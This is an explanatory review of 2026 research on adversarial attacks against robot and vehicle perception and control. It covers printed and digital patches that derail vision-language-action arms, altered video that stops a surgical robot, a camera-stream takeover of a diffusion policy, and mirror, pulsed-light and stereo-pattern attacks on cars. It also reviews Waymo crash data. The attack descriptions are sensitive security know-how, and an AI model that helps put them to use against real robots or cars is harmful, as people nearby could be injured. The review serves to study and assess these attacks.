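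Without a defence, 30 of the 40 attacks stopped the robot from reaching its goal. Some made it fall, and others sent it off course. The researchers ran each of these 30 attacks three times against that round's defence, and the robot reached its goal in only 11 of the 90 runs. The robot always reached its goal when the defence ran without an attack, so the defence programs did not cause these failures.

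False tilt readings caused several of the falls. An early filter rejected tilts above about 20°, so the attack program increased the false tilt gradually and toppled the robot with values the filter still accepted. When the defence lowered the limit to about 13°, the robot completed two of three runs. A later attack kept its false rotation speeds just below the filter's threshold.

These results agree with Shi and colleagues' findings that false orientation readings are dangerous and that a repair may last only until the next attack. But the accepted errors were several times larger than 3°, and nobody retrained the walking policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether Shi and colleagues' kind of repair would have held. It also followed only one sequence of eight rounds.

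In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked the arm movements of a real G1 instead of its walking. A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes it if the arm gets too close to an obstacle. The attacker only submits an ordinary task request, such as moving a hand to a particular point, before the robot carries out its original task. The robot can perform either task safely without the other, but after the extra task the arm starts the original one from a different position and may approach the obstacle too fast or at a bad angle.

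In one type of filter, an engineer sets the minimum rate at which the arm must return to a safe distance. In the case Bao and colleagues examined, the original setting was too low, and the arm could not turn away in time. A moderately higher setting prevented the collision, but a much higher one made the attack work again because no permitted command could achieve the required rate. The filter checks only the current step, so it cannot keep the arm from entering a position with no safe way out.

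The researchers tested one attack against each of seven filters on the real robot, and all seven attacks caused the same failure as in simulation. The attacker needed no access to the robot's software during the attack, but did need complete knowledge of the filter and its settings. The researchers had also placed the obstacle where it would block the arm only after the extra task. They do not know how often a robot in ordinary use would be in a position that allows such an attack.

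## Attacks on robot arms and surgical robots

In the attack on the real ANYmal, the attacker changed numbers inside the robot's software. Many robot arms now choose their movements from camera images, so an attacker may only need to alter the video or place a printed pattern where a camera will see it. Unlike a backdoor, this kind of attack does not require the attacker to interfere with the policy's training. Researchers tested many such attacks in simulators and laboratories in 2026.

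### From camera image to movement

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language-action models that receive camera images, a written instruction and the current position of the arm's joints. Each model outputs a short sequence of actions, each made up of seven numbers. Three change the gripper's position, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it.

A diffusion policy produces such a sequence by denoising, the technique that DiffusionDrive uses for driving paths. It starts from random actions, $a^K$, and removes a little of the estimated noise $K$ times. In simplified form, each step is

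$$a^{k-1}=a^{k}-\eta_k\,\epsilon(a^{k},k,c)$$

where ε is a neural network's estimate of the noise and $\eta_k$ is the step size. The condition $c$ is a list of numbers that describes the camera image and the robot's position. Some vision-language-action models, such as π0, use a close relative of this method called flow matching. Others, such as OpenVLA, pick each number from a fixed list, much as a language model picks words.

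Denoising does not remove an attacker's disturbance, because the disturbance is in $c$ and not in the actions. Every step uses the same $c$ and so pulls the actions towards a movement that fits the altered image. When Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) increased the number of denoising steps from 3 to 20 in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, their attack still shifted the movement about as far (152 pixels, compared with 140).

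### Why an error carries forward

A robot arm usually carries out several actions before it uses a new image. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, plans eight actions at a time and carries out 20 per second, so each plan covers 0.4 seconds. If the plan is wrong, the gripper may end up in an odd position or knock over a cup it was meant to lift. The next image shows the new scene accurately, but the policy may have been trained on few demonstrations that start from a similar scene.

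Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how much of the harm remains once the attack stops. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks, they pasted an adversarial patch into the camera images and waited until it began to affect the robot's actions. They then removed it, either at once or a few plans later, and let the control policy, OpenVLA-OFT, finish the task with clean images.

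For comparison, they disturbed other runs with a patch of random colours, or with random errors as large as those the adversarial patch caused. In one version, these errors kept the same direction throughout the run. The table gives the share of runs that still succeeded on LIBERO's long tasks:

| Disturbance | Removed at once | After 2 more plans | After 5 more plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 77.9% | 64.9% | 36.2% |
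| Errors of equal size, constant direction | 92.2% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Errors of equal size, changing direction | 97.4% | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Random patch | 94.8% | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Five plans take two seconds. The errors caused by the adversarial patch did much more damage than random errors of the same size, evidently because they pushed the arm in directions from which it could not easily recover.

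### The surgical study

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen et al., June 2026) describes attacks on policies that controlled a real surgical robot, the research version of the da Vinci. No hospital uses such policies yet. The researchers trained three kinds of policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0) on two subtasks, using soft tissue models (phantoms). In debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound, the robot had to pick up a piece of foam and drop it in a container. In suturing, it had to push a needle through a raised wound.

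The attacker altered the video on its way to the policy, as an intruder might during remote surgery over a shared network. One attack added the same faint pattern to every frame, and another computed a new pattern for each frame. The third used a small neural network to change each frame in a way that resembled a change in lighting. All three required access to the policy's parameters.

The study included 620 physical trials, with ten for each combination of policy, subtask and attack. This table gives the success rates when the attacker simply wanted to disrupt the robot, averaged over the three policies:

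| Change to the video | Debridement | Suturing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 60% |
| Random noise | 77% | 57% |
| Same pattern in every frame | 37% | 20% |
| New pattern for each frame | 0% | 0% |
| Lighting-like change | 0% | 0% |

Jin and colleagues report that the attacks reduced the robot's success rate by an average of 61%. Their results show that this means percentage points. The rate fell from about 72% to 11%, so the robot lost more than four-fifths of its successes. Random noise had little effect, so the attacks did more than lower the quality of the video.

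The researchers did not test ordinary changes in lighting, so the lighting-like attack does not show that a flickering lamp could stop an operation. Training penalised the attacking network for any change that adjusting brightness, contrast or gamma (the balance of dark and light tones) could not reproduce. The network could still make such changes if they did enough damage, and it chose a new change for every frame.

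Other attacks were meant to steer the robot by pushing one joint in a chosen direction. These caused nearly as many failures but gave the attacker little control. At best, the joint moved 4.6% further in the chosen direction at each step of debridement, and 0.7% further in suturing. Some attacks moved it slightly the wrong way. The small shifts could add up over many steps.

A surgeon would supervise the robot and could intervene. In what they call an informal experiment, the researchers showed nine students from their laboratory recordings of debridement under attack. On average, the students noticed the attack that computed a new pattern for each frame after 1.8 seconds, because the computation visibly slowed the video. They took 5.2 seconds to notice the lighting-like attack, and by then the instrument was 43 millimetres from its normal path. A surgeon might react faster, though perhaps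 not after watching hundreds of uneventful procedures.

### Taking over a robot through its camera stream

The attack by Yin and colleagues, also from June 2026, gives a person continuous control of a robot that runs a diffusion policy. The attacker prepares four patterns in advance, one for biasing the policy's movements in each direction (forwards, backwards, left and right). An operator watches the robot and holds down a key to insert one of the patterns into its camera stream. When the operator lets go, the robot returns to its own task.

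The researchers tested this on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block in a flat simulated world, delivering a package with a simulated drone, driving through a simulated indoor space, and driving through a real one. Four researchers acted as operators and tried to send the robot to a location whose marker only they could see. They succeeded in all 40 trials on each task, though with that many trials the true success rate could still be as low as 93%.

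In the simulated indoor space, individual patterns moved the robot in the intended direction only 66% to 70% of the time. The operators still reached every target because they could see each error and correct it with another pattern. When the researchers used one pattern throughout a run, the robot drifted steadily off course.

An alternative attack, which used patterns meant to make the policy act as if its goal had moved, failed in all 40 trials on every task. In the block-pushing task, however, the policy had learned a single fixed goal. The policy failed in all 40 runs when the researchers actually moved the goal, so it could not supply useful movements for the attacker to copy. The comparison therefore shows a flaw in the alternative more than the strength of the takeover.

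The operators had far more control than the attackers in the surgical study. One likely reason is that the takeover patterns covered a quarter of the image and could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. A person watching the video would probably notice such a large disturbance. The attacker also needs the policy's parameters and access to the camera stream. The real robot was a small wheeled one, so nobody has yet shown such a takeover on a physical arm.

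### Printed patches and objects

An attacker who uses a printed object does not need access to the video. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, printed a patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it facing the overhead camera of a real arm. The attacker designs the patch using information from inside the model and only the opening frames of a run. Yang and colleagues placed a textured ball with a radius of 3 centimetres near a two-armed robot. Designing the texture in a simulator, using only the models' outputs, took about a week of computing.

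| Study | Model and task | Success without the object | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA, bottle into pot | 72% | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA, toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues | RDT, five tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | π0, five tasks | 60.2% | 28.4% |

Wang and colleagues ran 50 trials per condition, so chance cannot explain drops of 50 and 60 percentage points. Yang and colleagues do not say how many trials they ran on the real robot, where success rates fell by 25.6 and 31.8 points. They report these drops as 81.4% and 82.2%, but those figures are the share of the simulated drop that remained on the real robot.

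Neither study tested a harmless object in the same place. This matters most for the ball, because both models were already sensitive to clutter. In simulation without the ball, random objects, lighting and materials cut RDT's success rate from 57.1% to 33.5% and π0's from 75.1% to 35.4%. A plain ball might therefore have caused part of the effect.

### How to read an attack success rate

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, included the missing control. They designed patches that look like ordinary pictures and are meant to make the robot freeze or move in a chosen direction. Like many studies, theirs defines the attack success rate as the share of attacked runs in which the robot fails its task:

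$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{N_{\text{fail}}}{N}$$

This counts every failure, including those that would have happened anyway. It also does not measure whether the robot made the movement the attacker wanted. The table gives the failure rates in simulation, averaged over LIBERO's four sets of tasks:

| Condition | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Harmless patch | 39.5% | 20.8% |
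| Older attack, outputs only | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| New attack, outputs only | 86.0% | 100% |
| New attack, with parameters | 100% | 100% |

A harmless patch caused OpenVLA to fail almost as often as the attack with a 42.3% success rate. On two of the four sets of tasks, the older attack caused fewer failures than the harmless patch.

If $A$ is the failure rate under attack and $C$ is the failure rate with a harmless patch, a fairer measure is

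$$\frac{A-C}{1-C}$$

This estimates the share of otherwise successful runs that the attack caused to fail, assuming it did not make any failing runs succeed. For OpenVLA, the estimate is about 5% for the older attack and 77% for the new one without parameters. The new attack is clearly effective, but 86% overstates its contribution.

The effect of an unoptimised patch varies greatly between models. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, placed a simulated patch 25 centimetres square under the object the robot had to handle. A patch of random colours reduced the success rate of one model, FastWAM, from 95.5% to 62.25%, and the better of two optimised patches reduced it to 32.5%. More than half of the total drop therefore came from simply having a patch there. Random colours had much less effect on another model, LaWAM, whose success rate fell from 99% to 92.25%.

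On long tasks, the random patch alone cut FastWAM's success rate from 93% to 42%. So a plain sheet of paper might account for a substantial part of the drop from 72% to 12% on the real arm, although that experiment used a different model and patch position.

Failure rates from separate studies can also be hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report that an older attack made OpenVLA fail in 12% of runs on LIBERO's long tasks when the attacker saw only the first ten frames. Han and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed 46.3% of the time on the same tasks with no attack. The two groups must have selected or scored their runs differently, or used different versions of the model.

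### How far the results reach

Most of these attacks require the policy's parameters. An attacker can download those of OpenVLA and π0 and use a copy of the model to prepare an adversarial patch. If a company trains such a model further for its own robots, its parameters will differ, so the attack would have to work on a model the attacker has not seen.

The outputs-only attack by Han and colleagues works without the model's parameters, but in its standard form it makes 204,800 queries to the model for each patch. In one test with 12,800 queries, the failure rate was 49%. An attacker could hardly run that many trials unnoticed on somebody else's robot, so even this attack is practical mainly for someone with a copy of the model.

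The best evidence for transfer to an unseen model comes from Liu and colleagues. They optimised their patches on FastWAM alone, yet the better one cut LaWAM's success rate from 99% to about 37%. Both models worked in the same simulator on the same tasks, so the test did not cover transfer to a new workplace.

In the surgical study, a fixed pattern prepared for ACT transferred poorly to π0. The lighting-like attack transferred between the two policies, but was much less effective when the researchers prepared it on debridement and used it on suturing.

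Attacks can fail even when the attacker has full access to the model. *PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used one attack method on three models that both make predictions about the scene and choose actions, and optimised a separate patch for each. FastWAM's success rate fell from 92.4% to zero, but LingBot-VA's fell only from 92.4% to 87.2% and Cosmos Policy's from 96.8% to 89.2%. LingBot-VA's success rate was slightly higher under four older attacks than under no attack, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

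The same researchers attacked a real arm that ran another version of FastWAM. The arm failed in all ten trials on each of three tasks. But they added the patch to the video digitally, so it always had the same size, colours and position in the image. A printed patch looks different as the light changes, and the arm may hide it.

Han and colleagues printed a patch for a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back. This makes the patch a likely cause, but they do not report how many trials they ran. The figures in the "physical" columns of their results table also come from simulation. The heading means that the researchers designed the patches on a model trained with recordings of real robots.

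These studies also cover a narrow range of tasks. Several rely on LIBERO, which has only ten tasks in each of its four sets. Wang and colleagues found that their attack was weaker on short, tightly constrained movements, where the robot could correct small deviations before the end.

### High scores and moved cameras

Models that score almost perfectly on LIBERO can fail without any attacker. The benchmark study *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changed only the robot's set-up, not the tasks, by varying factors such as camera position, camera calibration and signal timing. Nine vision-language-action models succeeded in 93% to 98% of standard runs. For the eight models tested on all four sets of tasks, the pooled success rate fell to 76.7% with medium changes and 50.9% with the largest ones. Changes to camera position had the largest effect.

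These tests changed one thing at a time, in simulation and on one type of robot. They do not show how often a real camera gets knocked that far out of place. But the predictive red teaming study found a similar weakness on a real arm when the table's height changed.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), an earlier benchmark of ordinary scene changes, reports that moving the camera can make a model misjudge where the target object is, and that moving a light can do the same by casting new shadows. In *VLA-Retain* (2026), changing the lighting usually did less harm than moving the camera. Four of five models succeeded in at least 95% of runs under changed lighting, but the five models' success rates ranged from 6% to 81% when the camera was moved.

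Training can remove much of this weakness. In *VLA-Retain*, success rates with a moved camera ranged from 35% to 95% after further training. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) describes a model designed to work with different camera arrangements. When the cameras were moved to positions absent from its training data, its success rate fell by 0.81 percentage points, compared with 16 points for π0.5, a newer version of π0.

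## Attacks on real vehicle sensors

The robot arms in the previous section turn an image almost directly into a movement, whereas many self-driving cars have several programs between the camera and the brakes. Each program can correct an error or make it worse, so an attack that fools a sensor may have no effect on the car's driving. The evidence so far suggests that it is easier to make a car stop for a nonexistent object than to make it ignore a real one.

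### From the sensor to the brakes

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, traces errors through the usual chain of programs. A detector finds objects in each camera image or lidar scan. (Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.) Sensor fusion combines the results from different sensors. A tracker links detections of the same object over time, and a predictor estimates where the object will go. The planner then decides whether to drive on, stop or change lanes, and a controller operates the brakes and steering.

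Sensor fusion can compensate for an error in one sensor's data. For example, if an attacker removes an obstacle from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had tested only 4 on a system with sensor fusion.

A tracker can filter out a detection error or prolong its effect. According to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the tracker in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, starts following an object after detecting it in four consecutive frames and drops it after missing it in six.

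If an attack works independently in 60% of frames, it is better at creating a false obstacle than at hiding a real one. Creating an obstacle takes four successes in a row. The chance of this from any given frame is 13%, so the tracker will soon pick the obstacle up. The tracker then drops it only if the attack fails six times in a row, which has a probability of 0.4%. Hiding a real object that the tracker is already following takes six successes in a row, which has a probability of 4.7%.

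Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to fake an obstacle less than 5 metres from a modern lidar. A false car farther away may be enough to make the victim brake if it seems to be moving into the victim's path, because the planner responds to the predicted collision. But Apollo smooths each object's path before predicting its movement, and may make no prediction for a slow object. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car led a predictor to forecast that the car would move. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would make no prediction for such a car.

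### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing two images taken side by side. The nearer an object is, the more its position differs between the images:

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance to the object, $d$ is the difference in pixels between the object's positions in the two images, $B$ is the distance between the lenses and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. To measure $d$, the software takes a small patch of one image and looks for the best match in the other. On a striped or chequered surface, several patches match almost equally well.

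Suppose $fB$ is 84 and an object is 12 metres away, so $d$ is 7 pixels. If the pattern repeats every 3 pixels and the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, $d$ becomes 10 or 4, and the estimated distance becomes 8.4 or 21 metres. The same mismatch causes a larger error when it makes the object seem farther away.

In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns. With a commercial camera, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Unlike the makers of adversarial patches, they did not need to optimise the pattern against a neural network. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, presumably because small differences in sampling and calibration determine which of several similar matches is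 chosen.

The researchers tested two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial cameras. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. A camera that takes 20 frames a second captures about ten in that time, more than enough for a tracker like Apollo's to pick up a false obstacle. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour.

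According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it then seemed closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, warned that sudden braking could endanger the vehicles behind. She also said the error can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects form similar patterns. The braking test covered only errors that make an obstacle seem too close. An obstacle that seems 20 metres too far away could make a car brake too late, which might be more dangerous.

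A fault in one lens of a stereo camera can distort its depth readings even when the other lens is undamaged. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put a scratched glass cover over one lens and a clean cover over the other. The camera then reported a false surface much closer than the real one.

### Pulsed light

Many cameras merge several exposures of different lengths into one image so that both bright and dark areas remain visible. This works well only if the light stays steady between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsed light at cameras so that some exposures received more of it than others. Compared with steady light, the pulses made half of an iPhone's video frames at least 80% darker, while some other cameras produced brighter images.

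They also tested a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, by placing the pulsed light 3 metres in front of the camera. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under the pulsed light it displayed neither. A traffic cone became at least 50% darker than normal in 23% of frames, although in most frames it was brighter.

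The car never moved, and Domeke and colleagues say the test does not establish a failure of planning or control. The test also did not compare the attack with a steady light of the same strength, so ordinary glare may have caused some of the effect. In the laboratory, even a camera that took only single exposures produced much darker images in more than a quarter of frames. In simulation, the attack was strongest at night and at short range, and weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres.

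### False obstacles in lidar

Early attacks on lidar used a laser to add false points to a scan. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that replaying such points without adapting them to the detector never created an obstacle in Apollo, partly because a real car produces many more points over a wider angle. Later attacks arranged the points to fool the detector. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes attacks meant to create a false vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead, which could make a fast-moving car brake hard.

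A mirror can create a false obstacle without a laser or any electronics. It redirects the lidar's own pulses towards a real object, but the lidar calculates the object's position as if the pulses had travelled in a straight line, so a copy of the object appears behind the mirror. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a real vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware braked for such copies. The researchers tested it only at low speed and in clear, dry weather.

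In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) simulated the consequences for other traffic. The attacked car stopped for the false obstacle in every drive, and whenever another car was following, that car hit it from behind. An unnecessary stop can therefore cause a crash, but how often this happened in real traffic would depend on how closely people follow and how quickly they react.

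### Road markings and lane keeping

Lane-keeping software is exposed to attacks on its camera because it steers by the lane lines in the image. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested OpenPilot's lane-keeping software against road patches designed to look like dirt, using 80 attack scenarios created from recorded drives, half to the left and half to the right. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) credits this line of work with showing that a patch can make a car leave its lane before the driver can react.

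In a later simulation, described in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), patches moved a car running unmodified OpenPilot sideways by 0.8 to 1.2 metres. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 2.1 metres wide has only 0.75 metres to spare on each side, so even the smallest of these deviations would take it over the line. The 2020 tests mainly used a version of OpenPilot from December 2019, so they are weak evidence about current software.

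*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports an attack on a commercial car's traffic-sign recognition system. Altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the system in real driving, even though the researchers had no access to its internal parameters. They tested only one car, so the experiment could not show whether such attacks work on other cars.

### Why fooling a detector may not be enough

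The main objection to this research is that most studies measure how often a detector fails, not how often a car drives dangerously. Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this objection on stop signs. They printed signs altered by three well-known attacks and filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They then measured how often four detectors missed the signs at each distance and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller.

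The most effective attack made the car's detector miss the stop sign in 71% of frames, averaged over all distances. But none of the attacks made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, in ten runs per attack at each speed.

Braking distance explains much of this result. A car travelling at speed $v$ that slows at a rate $b$ needs a distance of

$$D=\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. From 30 miles per hour, at 6 metres per second squared, this is about 15 metres. One of the attacked signs remained visible to the detector in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. At that rate, six misses in a row have a probability of less than one in a million, so a tracker with Apollo's settings would almost certainly still be following the sign when the car had to brake.

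The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect on the detector, YOLO v2, which cannot find an unaltered stop sign more than 20 metres away. By the same measure, it would miss an unaltered sign in 66% of frames, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

The simulation may have somewhat underestimated the older attacks. It dropped detections at random, frame by frame, whereas real misses probably come in runs because consecutive images are similar. An attacker needs long runs of misses to make the tracker lose the sign.

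Much of the same group later tested four commercial car models from best-selling US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They tried to hide stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed-limit signs with patches designed on public detectors. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three trials and 2 succeeded in all three, both involving stop signs and the same car. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported on research detectors.

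In three of the four cars, the system remembered a sign until the car had passed it. The researchers showed a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past its position, and the system still responded as if the sign were there. If there are $n$ moments at which the system could detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $q$, then

$$\Pr(\text{hide a real sign})=q^n,\qquad \Pr(\text{create a false sign})=1-(1-q)^n$$

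provided the moments are independent. With ten such moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds overall in only 35% of attempts. One that creates a false sign just 10% of the time succeeds in 65%. Memory protects against hidden signs but makes false ones more effective.

These tests measured whether the sign appeared on the car's display, not whether the car obeyed it. The cars also drove at only 5 miles per hour, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour. Hiding attacks might work more often at normal speeds, because the camera would have much less time to detect the sign.

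Other parts of a driving system can also overrule a fooled neural network. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) put adversarial patches in front of three complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Two of these, NEAT and TCP, steer towards the next GPS target if the network's path points too far away from it. To steer such a car off course, an attacker has to fool the network and also keep the path close enough to the target's direction to avoid triggering this rule.

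### Attacks designed for the whole system

Wang and colleagues developed a stronger attack to address their own objection. Older attacks gave equal weight to every size at which the sign might appear in the image. But as a car approaches a sign, its camera records many more frames from far away, when the sign looks small, than from close up. The new attack weights each size by how often it appears. It also concentrates on distances where detecting the sign can still affect whether the car stops in time.

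The table gives the share of trials in which the simulated car ran the stop sign. It omits speeds at which the car did not reliably stop even for an unaltered sign.

| Detector | Speed | Older attack | Whole-system attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
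| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rose from zero to about 72%. The 10% result required an extra change to the attack. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The older attacks failed largely because their designers optimised them for the wrong distances.

Hard braking was another reason the older attacks caused no violations. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needed about 36 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour, so it had to detect the sign from farther away, where the sign is easier to hide. An older attack on YOLO v5 then caused a violation in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's.

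The objection is weaker for pedestrians. An older attack that used a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian already led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs, and the whole-system version raised this to 82%. But the comparison did not include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without the attack.

All these violations and collisions occurred in a simulator, where the car relied on one camera to detect the sign or pedestrian. Lidar could detect the pedestrian independently, and a map could record the stop sign. The results show that a tracker and planner are not enough to stop a well-designed attack, but they do not show that a robotaxi with several sensors would fail in the same way.

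Newer attacks also target the car's behaviour. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on an attacker's vehicle that distorts that vehicle's apparent position as the victim's viewpoint changes. The victim's tracker and predictor turn a series of small errors into an apparent move into the victim's lane, so the victim slows down. *Beyond Crash* (2026) extends closed-loop attacks to hijacking a car's route, and includes physical tests on a small model car running TCP.

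### Attacks that exploit caution

Wong and colleagues found that attacks meant to stop a car often worked on different driving systems, while steering attacks needed more adaptation to each system. An attacker may not need to fool a sensor to stop a car, because a planner can stop the car even when it receives a correct description of harmless objects.

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched for faults in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Their program, PlanFuzz, adds ordinary objects to simulated scenes, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles and other vehicles. It restricts the objects' positions and movements so that, under normal driving rules, the car should have no reason to change its plan. If the planner changes it anyway, the program has found a fault. To guide the search, PlanFuzz measures how close each scene comes to changing the planner's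 decision.

It found nine previously unknown faults, with at least one in each planner. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulated case studies, cars stopped permanently on an empty road because of boxes that were entirely off the road, or in front of an empty junction because of parked bicycles. Another car gave up a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that was not going to change lanes.

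One of the faults came from a safety margin in Apollo. To check whether a lane was clear, the planner added 0.4 metres to the side of each stationary object and calculated the remaining width. It did this even for objects outside the lane, so boxes on both sides could make the calculated width narrower than the car even though the car had enough room to pass.

Neither sensor fusion nor a better detector would fix this fault, because the boxes are real and the sensors locate them correctly. Removing the margin would let the car pass but also bring it closer to objects it might hit. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies prefer caution because a single fatal crash can badly damage their business. They cite a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block the road. Its display showed the surroundings correctly, which suggests a fault in planning,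 but no official report confirmed the cause.

PlanFuzz requires access to the planner's code, so it is mainly a tool for developers. An attacker who already knows of a fault needs only the boxes or bicycles to exploit it. The study found faults in hand-written rules and did not test planners that learn from data.

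## The record of deployed robotaxis

The boxes and bicycles in that study stopped simulated cars, but robotaxis on public roads also have faults that recur under particular conditions. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled its driverless cars because they drove past stopped school buses, failed to stop for flooded roads, entered closed freeway lanes and mishandled a police officer's signals. These cars still crash far less often than cars driven by humans.

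### Crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It calculates the human crash rates from police reports and official mileage estimates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

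| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo calculated the rates and reductions. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, a standard way to allow for chance in counts of rare events, to Waymo's crash counts. They don't allow for any error in the human benchmark. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo's cars had only three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

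An error in the benchmark could affect the results more than chance. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

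The reduction also varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with about 404 for human drivers, a reduction of 96%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025), had found the same reduction after 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. For rear-end crashes, the reduction is only 48%. These include crashes in which a human driver runs into a robotaxi, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

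*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles. It found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two studies count different kinds of crash over different periods, and Waymo weights its human benchmark towards busy districts, which probably raises that benchmark. Both studies support the conclusion that the cars crash less often overall, but the size of the benefit depends on how researchers measure it.

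### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes, because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison. It also leaves out freeways, where its mileage is still limited. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new car. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

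Waymo counts a crash only if its own vehicle was part of the collision. If a robotaxi stopped for no reason and the car behind swerved into a third car, that crash would not appear in Waymo's crash rates. Police data on human drivers follow the same rule. But a driving policy that brakes for false obstacles could endanger others without raising its own crash rate.

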